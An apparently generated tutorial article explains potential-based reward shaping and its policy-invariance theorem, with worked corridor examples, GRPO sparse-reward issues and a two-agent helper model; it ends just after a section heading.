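# Reward shaping that preserves optimal policies, and its use for goals that need another agent's help

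## Rewards, sparse goals and shaping: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. After each action it receives a number as its reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that led to high numbers. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training, so that the learner gets some feedback before it reaches its goal. This can speed up learning a great deal, but the learner may settle on behaviour that collects the extra rewards and neglects the goal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of shaping that avoids this problem, in which each state has a score and the extra reward for a step is the new state's score minus the old state's score.

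### A corridor with five cells

A learner starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, and its goal is to reach cell 5. The cell where the learner stands is the *state*. The learner has two *actions*, a step left and a step right (a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is). A move from one state to the next is a *transition*. In the corridor, the state and action determine the next state, but in most tasks chance plays a part and the same action from the same state can have different results. Each transition comes with a *reward*, a number that is 1 for the step into cell 5 and 0 for every other step. Cell 5 is a *terminal state*, meaning that reaching it ends the episode. A time limit can also cut an episode off in another cell, but that does not make the cell a terminal state.

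A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either one action or a probability for each action. To compare policies, we score each episode by its *return*, the sum of its rewards after each is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step after the first. With γ = 0.9, a learner that walks straight from cell 1 earns its reward on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. One that wastes two steps on the way gets 0.9⁵, about 0.590.

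The *state value* V(s) is the return a learner can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Q(s, a) therefore equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times V of the next state. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would do. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible value from every state. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to always step right.

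| Cell | V | Q of stepping right | Q of stepping left | Advantage of stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.656 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.810 | −0.190 |
| 5 (terminal) | 0 | – | – | – |

Cell 5 is the goal, but its value in the last row is zero because a state's value includes only rewards still to come, and there are none after a terminal state.

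Researchers call a task with these ingredients a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

### How reward changes the learner

A learner starts without that table, so it has to learn good behaviour from experience. There are two main ways to do this.

Value-based methods estimate the table itself. Q-learning, the best-known of them, keeps a running estimate of Q for every pair of state and action, and after each step it makes the correction

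Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new state, "max" picks the best-looking action there, and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the correction. The bracket compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one.

Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. On the first trip down the corridor, nothing changes until the last step, when the estimate for stepping right from cell 4 rises from 0 to 0.5. If the second trip goes straight to the goal, the step from cell 3 leads to a cell with a positive estimate, so the estimate for stepping right from cell 3 rises to 0.225. A third such trip raises the estimate for stepping right from cell 2, and a fourth does the same for cell 1. Updating one estimate from another, without waiting for the final outcome, is called *bootstrapping*. It carries information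 about the goal backwards, but in this simple version only about one cell per trip.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table. The learner runs some episodes, then changes its action probabilities in proportion to the return that followed each action, so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The raw return is noisy. If every episode of some task earns between 90 and 100, every action looks good, and the learner has to detect small differences amid a lot of chance variation. The usual solution is a *critic*, a learned estimate of V. An action becomes more likely if the return after it exceeds the critic's estimate for that state, and less likely if the return falls short. The return minus the critic's estimate is an estimate of the advantage. Methods that train a policy and a critic together are called actor-critic methods, and the critic often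 learns by bootstrapping, much as Q-learning does.

Both methods can learn which actions are better only if some lead to more reward than others. If every reward so far has been zero and every estimate started at zero, the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule is also zero, and the policy-gradient update favors no action over another.

### Success-only rewards

The corridor's reward is a *success-only reward*: 1 if the learner reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Researchers often call such rewards binary or sparse. A success-only reward is one kind of *task reward*, the reward that defines the goal and that the designer will use to judge the trained agent.

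A sparse reward is attractive because it specifies exactly what the designer wants and nothing about how to get there. The learner is free to find a route the designer never thought of, and if the test for success is sound, it can't earn reward for behavior that merely resembles success. In principle, a reward needs to do no more than this, but as Gupta and colleagues (2022) observed in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, in practice people often write more detailed rewards that also hint at how to do the task.

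They do so because learning from success alone is slow. A learner with no information moves at random, and in a corridor of N cells a random walk from one end takes N(N − 1) steps on average to reach the other. That is 20 steps for five cells and 2,450 for fifty. In a corridor, the learner can always undo a wrong step. Where a single wrong choice between two actions ends the attempt, a random learner gets through twenty choices in a row about once in a million tries, and it learns nothing until then. Success is even harder to reach if it also depends on what another agent does.

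Even after reaching the goal once, the learner still has to work out which of its actions deserve the credit. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a soccer player who gets no feedback until somebody scores. Hundreds of actions came before the goal, and some were probably mistakes.

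Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure of this difficulty. Their *reward horizon* is, roughly, how many decisions a learner must look ahead before the rewards it sees are enough to identify the best action now. From cell 1 of the corridor the horizon is four, because any shorter stretch of experience contains only zero rewards. The horizon can range from a single step, where each transition shows whether the choice was right, to the length of the whole task. Laud and DeJong built a simple learning algorithm that needs an amount of experience exponential in the horizon but independent of the total number of states. On their account, a large task with prompt feedback can be easier to learn than a small one with late feedback, and shaping works by shortening the horizon.

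### From pigeons to robots

Shaping adds a *shaping reward*, usually written F, to the unchanged task reward, and the learner trains on the sum. After training, F disappears and only the task reward counts. The designer therefore deliberately trains the learner on a different reward from the one the designer cares about. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* treats this as a design problem in its own right, in which the designer looks for the reward to give the agent that leads to the best score on the designer's own reward.

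The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where it means rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants (Fernandez, 2020, *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*). Papers on reinforcement learning tend to trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the lever-pressing rats of his 1938 book. One of them, *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, seems to be wrong in saying that Skinner had to reward any movement towards the lever. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, an apparatus controlled all the rewards in the 1938 experiments, and Skinner admitted some forty years later that he had never shaped lever pressing that way.

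In *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, Peterson dates the first real case of shaping to 1943, when Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill. Skinner worked the feeder switch by hand, rewarding the bird first for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it. The term first appeared in print in 1951, in a magazine article in which Skinner explained how to make a dog hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above it. Once that happens often, the trainer picks a higher line and rewards the dog only when its head rises above the new one.

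The size of the steps matters. Fernandez trained a nervous sheep called Fauna to accept brushing, and at one point tried to move Fauna straight from standing within a metre and a half of the trainer to eating from the trainer's hand, but Fauna mostly walked off. After the training went back to one small step at a time, Fauna accepted the brush in 29 of the last 30 trials.

Roboticists took up the idea in the early 1990s. Lu and colleagues cite Gullapalli and Barto, who trained a robot to press keys on a keyboard, and Mataric, who gave a group of mobile robots intermediate rewards while they learned to forage. In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) borrowed the trainer's vocabulary and set out to "shape" simulated and physical robots into a target behaviour. They found that results from simulation carried over smoothly to the physical robots.

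Skinner's trainer keeps raising the standard for a reward, so the dog soon earns nothing for lifting its head slightly. But in reinforcement learning the designer often fixes the extra rewards before training starts, as Laud and DeJong point out, and then leaves them in place. A program can then keep collecting a bonus for an early step long after it has mastered that step.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

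The best-known failure of shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated agent had to learn to balance on a bicycle while also learning to ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). They eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

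The bicycle agent learned correctly from rewards that favoured circling. It receives a bonus on the part of each circle where it heads towards the goal and no penalty on the rest, so another lap always increases its total reward. Klassen reduces the case to a short row of states with no discounting, where each ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and the step into the goal gives 100. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each ordinary step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so moving forward and back gains 1 and leaves the agent where it started. The agent can always get a higher total by repeating this once more before heading for the goal, so heading there now is never the best choice.

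Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the learner in the five-cell corridor gets a bonus b for every step to the right, with γ = 0.9. From cell 4 it can enter the goal for a return of 1 + b, or move back and forth between cells 4 and 3 forever for a return of about 4.74b. Moving back and forth gives the higher return once b exceeds roughly 0.27. With γ = 0.99, a more common setting, the limit drops to about 0.02. A small enough bonus is therefore harmless here, but the designer would need to calculate the limit in advance, which is rarely possible for any task worth training on.

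Harutyunyan and colleagues ran much the same test on a 20 by 20 grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. They used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and paid a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the learner with the bonus got worse as training went on, because it increasingly followed a loop instead of going to the goal. More training could not fix this, since the loop was the better policy under the rewards the learner received.

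The advice was correct in both failures, since riding towards the goal is the way to reach it, and so is moving right and down across the grid. The problem was how the designers turned that advice into numbers, and Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to the same source. An obvious repair is to subtract as much reward for moving away as the bonus adds for moving closer, so that going in a circle earns nothing. It is less obvious whether this is enough in every environment, given discounting and chance. Designers need to know which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing which policy is best.

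## Why a success-only reward teaches nothing when help is needed

A designer needs to know why a success-only reward is failing before adding an extra one. Some causes lie outside the learner, and no reward given to the learner can remove them. This is easiest to see when the goal depends on a second agent.

Suppose a warehouse robot, the *learner*, has to bring a crate to a loading bay. The crate is too heavy for one robot, so the learner has to call a second one, the *helper*, which may or may not come. The learner receives a success-only reward when the crate reaches the bay.

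### A model with three probabilities

An episode succeeds only if the learner asks for help, the helper responds, and the learner then finishes the job. Call the probability of asking p, the probability that the helper responds to a request h, and the probability of finishing once help has arrived g. Since the reward is either 1 or 0, the expected reward J is simply the chance of success:

J = p · h · g

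The model leaves out discounting. It also assumes that the learner can't succeed alone, and that asking more often doesn't change how the helper responds.

The learner controls p and g, while h belongs to the helper. A policy-gradient method changes the policy in whatever direction raises J, so it depends on how J reacts to small changes. If p rises by a small amount Δ while h and g stay fixed, J rises by Δ · h · g. Dividing by Δ gives the rate of change:

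∂J/∂p = h · g

In the same way, ∂J/∂g = p · h. Together these two rates are the learner's *gradient*.

Both rates depend on the helper's probability h, and if h = 0, both are zero whatever the values of p and g. The robot could call for help in every episode, or learn to steer the crate perfectly, and its reward would still be 0. Every policy then has the same return, so every policy is optimal and the reward gives a learning algorithm no signal to learn from.

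### One success in a thousand

Suppose instead that the helper sometimes responds, with p = 0.05, h = 0.1 and g = 0.2. Then J = 0.001, or one success in 1,000 episodes. ∂J/∂p is 0.02, so raising p from 0.05 to 0.06 would raise J from 0.001 to 0.0012. This gradient is small but positive, so following it would make the agent ask more often.

The learner doesn't know h or g, however, so it has to estimate the gradient from its episodes. The basic estimate of ∂J/∂p is the reward divided by p, which is 1/0.05 = 20 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one. On average, one episode in 1,000 succeeds, so the mean estimate is 20/1,000 = 0.02, the correct value. Until the first success, every estimate is 0, just as it would be if the helper never came.

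Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, makes the same distinction for language models working on hard mathematics problems. No amount of sampling produces a signal if the chance of success is exactly zero, whereas a chance close to zero does give a signal, but one that is negligible in any sample of realistic size.

A run of failures is weak evidence about which of the two is happening. A learner with J = 0.001 has a 37% chance of failing in all of its first 1,000 episodes and needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one success.

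### Why a group of failures produces no update

Rare success is a particular problem for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO has no critic, so the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 and each of the seven failures gets −0.125. If all eight fail, the average and every advantage are 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update.

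If each attempt succeeds with probability J = 0.001, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%, so only about one group in 125 changes the policy.

The first success in a group adds far more to the strength of the update than any later one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with 0-or-1 rewards and the usual scaling, the strength of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0 with no successes, 0.33 with one, and its maximum of 0.5 with four. A single success therefore produces an update about two thirds as strong as the maximum.

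All-fail groups are common even on tasks that need no help. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 attempts per question, nearly 45% of groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% contained none at the end. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with no correct attempt had a correlation of −0.86 with model performance. This is consistent with such problems holding training back, but weaker models also fail more often, so the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

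A model can have a respectable average success rate and still learn nothing from many of its tasks. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems that it solved 32.5% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, 56% of groups of two answers would have been both right or both wrong, leaving the model nothing to learn from. The measured figure was 90%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. A robot whose helper is on duty in some warehouses and absent from others would show the same pattern.

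All the ways to get more out of failed attempts depend on success being possible. The simplest is to use a larger group of attempts per problem. When Nie and colleagues went from four attempts to eight, accuracy after training rose from 28.4% to 81.7%, but many of their problems were within the model's reach. At a success probability of J = 0.001, even a group of 64 would contain no success about 94% of the time, and at J = 0 the size of the group makes no difference.

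Replacing the group's average with a fixed reference, so that every success counts as +1 and every failure as −1, raised accuracy to 73.8% with groups of four. All-fail groups now change the policy, but when the helper is absent, the changes average to zero. Every episode fails, so each episode in which the robot asked makes asking less likely, and each episode in which it didn't ask makes asking more likely. If the robot asks in 5% of episodes, the average effects on the log-odds of asking are 0.05 × (−0.95) and 0.95 × 0.05, which cancel. The policy drifts at random, even though a training log would show frequent updates.

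Beliaev instead starts the model partway through a correct solution, adjusts the length of this head start to keep the success rate near 50%, and removes it before training ends. For the smallest model tested, this more than doubled GRPO's accuracy with the same amount of training computation. The equivalent for the robot is to start episodes after the helper has arrived. Each episode then succeeds with probability g = 0.2, so only 17% of groups of eight episodes contain no success. The robot would learn to steer the crate, but it would not practice asking for help and would still need a helper to come.

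### Which probability is at fault

The success rate doesn't reveal which of the three probabilities is low, and the remedy depends on that.

| Situation | p | h | g | J | ∂J/∂p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable helper, seldom asked | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Responsive helper, hardly ever asked | 0.0025 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Helper who never responds | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
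| Two learners, neither taking part | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Because J is proportional to p, the last column is also the success rate of a learner that always asks. The learner succeeds in one episode in 1,000 with either the unreliable helper or the responsive one, but if it always asked, it would succeed in 2% of episodes with the unreliable helper and 40% with the responsive one.

When the helper responds to requests, the difficulty is exploration, and the learner's own behaviour has to change. Anything that gets the learner to ask more often will soon bring successes, which the task reward can then reinforce, so an extra reward during training is sensible to try.

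If the helper never responds, J stays at 0 even if a bonus for asking raises p from 0.05 to 1. The designer has to change the helper, replace it, or give the learner another route to the goal. Before the designer does so, it is worth checking whether h is zero for every request or only for the requests the learner makes now. A helper that ignores a vague call may answer one that includes a location. If so, the problem is one of exploration, because the learner can still raise its reward by changing what it does.

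### When both agents are learning

If the helper is also learning from the shared reward, h can change too, at the rate ∂J/∂h = p · g. At p = h = 0, both ∂J/∂p and ∂J/∂h are zero, because the robot has no reason to call if the helper never answers, and the helper has nothing to learn from if the robot never calls. J would rise from 0 to 0.05 if both probabilities moved to 0.5, but neither rate reflects this gain because each is calculated with the other agent's probability held fixed.

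A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) considers agents that each follow their own gradient, store their policies as tables of probabilities, and always have some chance of visiting every state. It proves that their resting points, where following the gradients no longer changes any agent's policy, are exactly the Nash equilibria. With a single learner, any such point is a best policy, but several learners can rest at a poor set of policies, such as p = h = 0, which is about as poor as possible.

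In practice, most learned policies never give an action a probability of exactly zero, because they compute probabilities with the softmax function, which can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2014) describes two agents with softmax policies that at first moved towards a poor equilibrium. Because they never fully reached it, they kept a small incentive to change and eventually converged on the best joint behaviour. But that was a very small problem. With p = h = 0.001 and g = 0.2, success comes on average once in five million episodes, so the learners will hardly ever sample the gradient even though it is no longer zero.

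If failed attempts are penalised, training drives agents that start near the flat point back to it. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) analyses two agents that each decide whether to take part in a joint action. The reward is 1 if both do, −1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When each takes part less than a third of the time, either agent lowers the reward by taking part more often, so gradient training reduces both probabilities to zero. If both start at 0.1, increasing both together raises the reward only if they jump past about 0.57. The crate robot faces a milder version of this problem even with a fixed helper. If the penalty for each call exceeds h · g, which is 0.02 in the first row of the table, the robot will learn to stop calling.

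The same difficulty has appeared in cooperative tasks where the team earns a reward only for joint success. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, had two agents push a box to a wall. The box moved only when both pushed in the same direction at the same time, and the reward came only at the wall. Every comparison method struggled to earn any reward, including several with a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Their own methods, which gave each agent a bonus for affecting what happened to the other, learned the task quickly. Because moving the box took both agents, they received this bonus with their first joint push, long before the box reached the wall.

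Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, found something similar with teams of three to six simulated rovers. In their hardest setting, the reward was 1 if all the rovers observed a single distant target at once, and 0 otherwise. Teams failed when each rover received a bonus for its own new observations, but succeeded when the bonus depended on what each rover added to the team's joint observations. In this task, the bonus was also scaled by the target's value when a rover came within range, so it gave some information about the goal as well as encouraging exploration. Still, the failure of the individual bonuses is what one would expect from the product p · h, since separate exploration seldom makes both factors large at once.

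A shared reward also makes credit assignment harder, because it doesn't show which agent's actions earned it. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where agents open doors for each other. Another problem can arise when one agent learns a reasonable policy before its teammate. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) warn that the team then has less reason to explore, because new behaviour could disrupt what the first agent already does well.

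### What to check before shaping

1. Is success reachable at all? Make the learner ask in every episode and count the responses. If h is 0.1, about 30 requests give a 95% chance of at least one response, which is far cheaper than waiting some 3,000 ordinary episodes for a success. Then start some episodes with help already given, to measure g.
2. How often does training sample a success? Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, who once watched a reward stay at 0.000 for 156 steps, recommends logging the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, with all-fail and all-success groups counted separately. Break the figures down by task, since an average can hide tasks that never succeed.
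3. Whose behaviour must change? If the helper responds but the learner rarely asks, it is the learner's. If the helper never responds to any request, it is the helper's. If both are learning and neither takes part, both have to change together.

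## The potential-based rule and why it leaves the best policy unchanged

An extra reward could help a robot that rarely calls a responsive helper, provided the reward doesn't change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that one form of shaping reward meets this condition in every environment, and that any other form fails in some environments.

### The theorem

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, to express how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the shaping reward is

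F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task itself.

According to the theorem, this form of F is sufficient for *policy invariance*, which means that the shaped task and the original task have exactly the same optimal policies. The form is also necessary to guarantee policy invariance in general, because for any other F there is some environment and some task reward for which shaping changes the optimal policy.

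Klassen assumes that the task has a finite number of states and that γ is below 1. It can equal 1 only if there is a final state that every policy is certain to reach and that yields no further reward. The potential must be 0 at terminal states and stay fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses the need for a fixed potential because many current systems revise their extra rewards as they learn.

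The theorem does not require the potential to be accurate. Choosing its values at random may slow learning badly, but the best policy stays the same.

### A worked corridor

Take a corridor of four cells with the goal in cell 4, γ = 0.9, and a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The designer sets the potentials of the four cells to 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0. A learner that walks straight to the goal receives these shaping rewards:

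| Step | Shaping reward | Discount | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.198 |
| Cell 3 to the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.81 | −0.648 |
| Total | | | −0.200 |

The learner gets a positive shaping reward for each of the first two steps, before it receives any task reward. On the last step it loses 0.8 in shaping reward but receives the task reward of 1, so it isn't punished overall for succeeding. The loss cancels the earlier gains and leaves a shaping total of −0.2, which is minus the potential of the starting cell.

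Now suppose the learner steps from cell 1 to cell 2, goes back to cell 1, and then walks to the goal. The step back gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32. The five shaping rewards are 0.25, −0.32, 0.25, 0.22 and −0.8, and their discounted sum is

0.25 − 0.288 + 0.2025 + 0.16038 − 0.52488 = −0.2

The detour changes the individual shaping rewards but not their total. Its only lasting effect is to delay the task reward by two steps, which reduces its value from 0.81 to 0.656.

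### Proof by telescoping

The two totals agree because the potentials in between cancel. Consider any episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T. After discounting, the shaping reward for the first step is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and for the second it is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. In the same way, the third step subtracts the γ²Φ(s₂) that the second added. This *telescoping* continues to the end of the episode and leaves only the first and last potentials:

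discounted sum of F = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a terminal state, Φ(s_T) is 0. If it never ends, γ^T shrinks towards 0 and the first term disappears in the limit. In both cases the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner does. The learner's policy doesn't affect its starting state, so it can't change this amount.

The argument also holds when transitions are random, because the cancellation happens in each episode whether the learner chose a transition or a random event caused it. If the start state is random, every policy's expected return shifts by the average of −Φ over the possible start states.

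The name "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object through certain force fields depends only on where the path begins and ends. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) make this analogy formal, with potential-based shaping in the role of the gradient. They also point out that the potentials must be bounded when there are infinitely many states. For example, in an endless corridor where cell n has potential (10/9)^n and γ = 0.9, each step outwards gives a shaping reward of exactly 0, because the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it. A learner that starts in cell 0 and walks outwards forever collects 0 in total, while one that reaches a goal collects −1 on top of its task reward. The intermediate potentials still cancel, but on the endless walk the discounted potential of the latest cell stays at 1 instead of shrinking to 0. This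 can't happen with finitely many states, because their potentials are always bounded.

### Every policy shifts by the same amount

Since the shaping rewards always add up to −Φ(s₀), the theorem holds for more than the best policy. Every policy's return from a given start moves by the same constant, so the second-best policy stays second-best, and the worst stays worst. *Policy ranking* in this sense is what *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives from the constant shift. For three ways of behaving in the corridor, the returns are:

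| Behaviour from cell 1 | Task return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.810 | 0.610 |
| One detour back to cell 1 | 0.656 | 0.456 |
| Never reaches the goal | 0 | −0.200 |

The gaps between the rows are the same in both columns.

If the helper never responds, no choice of potential can make calling for help worthwhile for the crate robot. Every policy has a return of 0 before shaping and −Φ(s₀) after it, so all policies remain equally good, even though the robot may receive plenty of feedback during an episode.

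### Proof through the Bellman equation

Telescoping compares whole episodes. A method such as Q-learning compares actions in a single state, and a different proof shows what happens there. It starts from the *Bellman equation*, which the optimal action values Q* satisfy:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, ·) ]

Here R is the task reward and E is the average over the possible next states s′. When γ is below 1, Q* is the only bounded function that satisfies the equation.

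Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, ·) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The two terms after R are the shaping reward F. If we write Q′ for Q* − Φ, the line becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q′(s′, ·) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, so Q′ must be its optimal action value. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays the same.

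In the corridor the values come out as follows. A step left from cell 1 leaves the learner in cell 1.

| Cell | Φ | Right, original | Left, original | Right, shaped | Left, shaped | Gap in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.610 | 0.529 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.400 | 0.229 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.190 |

The shaped values fall as the learner gets closer to the goal, because it has already received more of the reward for progress. The choice of action depends on the differences between values within a row, which shaping does not change.

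The same algebra works for any fixed policy if we replace the "max" with the action that the policy takes. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a chapter of online course notes, uses this to show that shaping leaves the advantage of every action unchanged and preserves near-optimality. For example, a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return in the shaped task falls exactly 0.05 short in the original. This matters in practice because training seldom finds a perfectly optimal policy, and a theorem about optimal policies alone would not rule out that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is useless for the original.

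### An earlier result from operations research

The sufficiency half predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (1975), Porteus studied ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. The aim was to speed up calculation for problems whose rewards and transition probabilities are already known. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a result similar to that of Ng and colleagues, and also described changes to the transition probabilities that keep the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues rediscovered the reward transformation, used it in training, and added the necessity half.

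### What a learner earns by going in a loop

Without discounting, a learner gains no net shaping reward from going round a loop, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. This is a common explanation of potential-based shaping, and Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, offers it as an intuition for the undiscounted case. In Klassen's row of states, for example, each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and a bonus of 3 for moving forward made endless back-and-forth worthwhile. If potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 replace the bonus, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −4. Going forward and back then totals −2, the same as without shaping.

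With γ below 1, the statement is wrong. A learner that leaves state s and returns k steps later collects

γ^k Φ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ^k) Φ(s)

which is 0 only if Φ(s) is 0. In the four-cell corridor, going from cell 1 to cell 2 and back gives 0.25 for the step out and a discounted −0.288 for the step back, a net loss of 0.038.

A loop can also give a positive total reward. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so that the four cells have potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0. The step from cell 1 to cell 2 now gives 1.2 and the step back gives −0.7, for a discounted total of 0.57. The learner has gained reward by returning to where it started, which seems to be the same problem as in the bicycle example.

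The loop gains the learner 0.57 but reduces the value of later shaping rewards by the same amount. From cell 1, the remaining shaping rewards are worth 3 in total, whichever route the learner takes. After the loop, those same rewards are two steps further away and worth only 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so adding the 0.57 brings the total back to 3. Even a learner that loops forever collects only 3, while one that walks straight to the goal collects 3 plus a task reward worth 0.81. Single steps and whole loops can earn positive shaping reward, but no policy does better overall by looping.

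Making the shaping rewards around every loop add up to zero can change the best policy. The simplest way to do it is to leave out γ and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and Parr notes that people sometimes skip the discount. If the corridor's original potentials are doubled to 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 0, a learner in cell 3 gets 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for entering the goal. Moving back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever gives −0.6, +0.6, −0.6 and so on, which adds up to about −0.32 after discounting, so the learner does better by never finishing. With γ included, entering the goal still gives −0.6, but moving back and forth gives a discounted total of −1.6, and the difference is exactly the task reward of 1. Subtracting as much for moving away as the learner gains for moving closer therefore isn't always enough, because the discount in the shaping reward has to match the discount in the return.

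### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The plain difference fails in one particular corridor. The necessity half of the theorem establishes more generally that every shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one possible environment. Lu and colleagues give a three-state construction modelled on the 1999 proof.

Call the states "start", "stop" and "end". In the start state the learner has two actions, one that leads directly to the end and one that leads to the stop and from there to the end. Let D be the extra shaping reward that it collects by going through the stop:

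D = F(start, stop) + γF(stop, end) − F(start, end)

If F is potential-based, D is 0, since both routes begin and finish in the same states. The converse also holds. Suppose D is 0 whichever two states we use as the start and the stop. We can then define Φ(s) as −F(s, end), and rearranging D = 0 gives

F(start, stop) = γΦ(stop) − Φ(start)

which is the potential-based form. A shaping reward that lacks this form must therefore have a D other than 0 for some pair of states, and those are the states to build the environment from.

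Suppose D is positive, and let the task reward be D/2 for the direct step to the end and 0 for every other step. In the original task, the direct route is better by D/2. Shaping adds D more to the route through the stop than to the direct route, so the route through the stop becomes better by D/2. If D is negative, the same task reward makes the route through the stop best in the original task and the direct route best after shaping, so shaping reverses the choice in both cases.

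If a shaping reward F depends on the action as well as the two states, it is even easier to find a task where F changes which policies are optimal. Suppose two actions lead from s to the same next state, and F is higher for one of them. If the task reward is 0 everywhere, both actions are equally good in the original task, but shaping makes one strictly worse. Jenner and colleagues use this case as a step in their proof.

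The reversal can happen in an ordinary environment. Suppose a designer gives the crate robot a one-off bonus of 0.3 for calling the helper, and some of the crates are light. With a light crate, the robot can succeed alone in three steps, for a return of 0.81, or call the helper first and succeed in five, for 0.656. The bonus raises the return from calling to 0.956, so the robot learns to call for help it doesn't need.

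### What necessity does not imply

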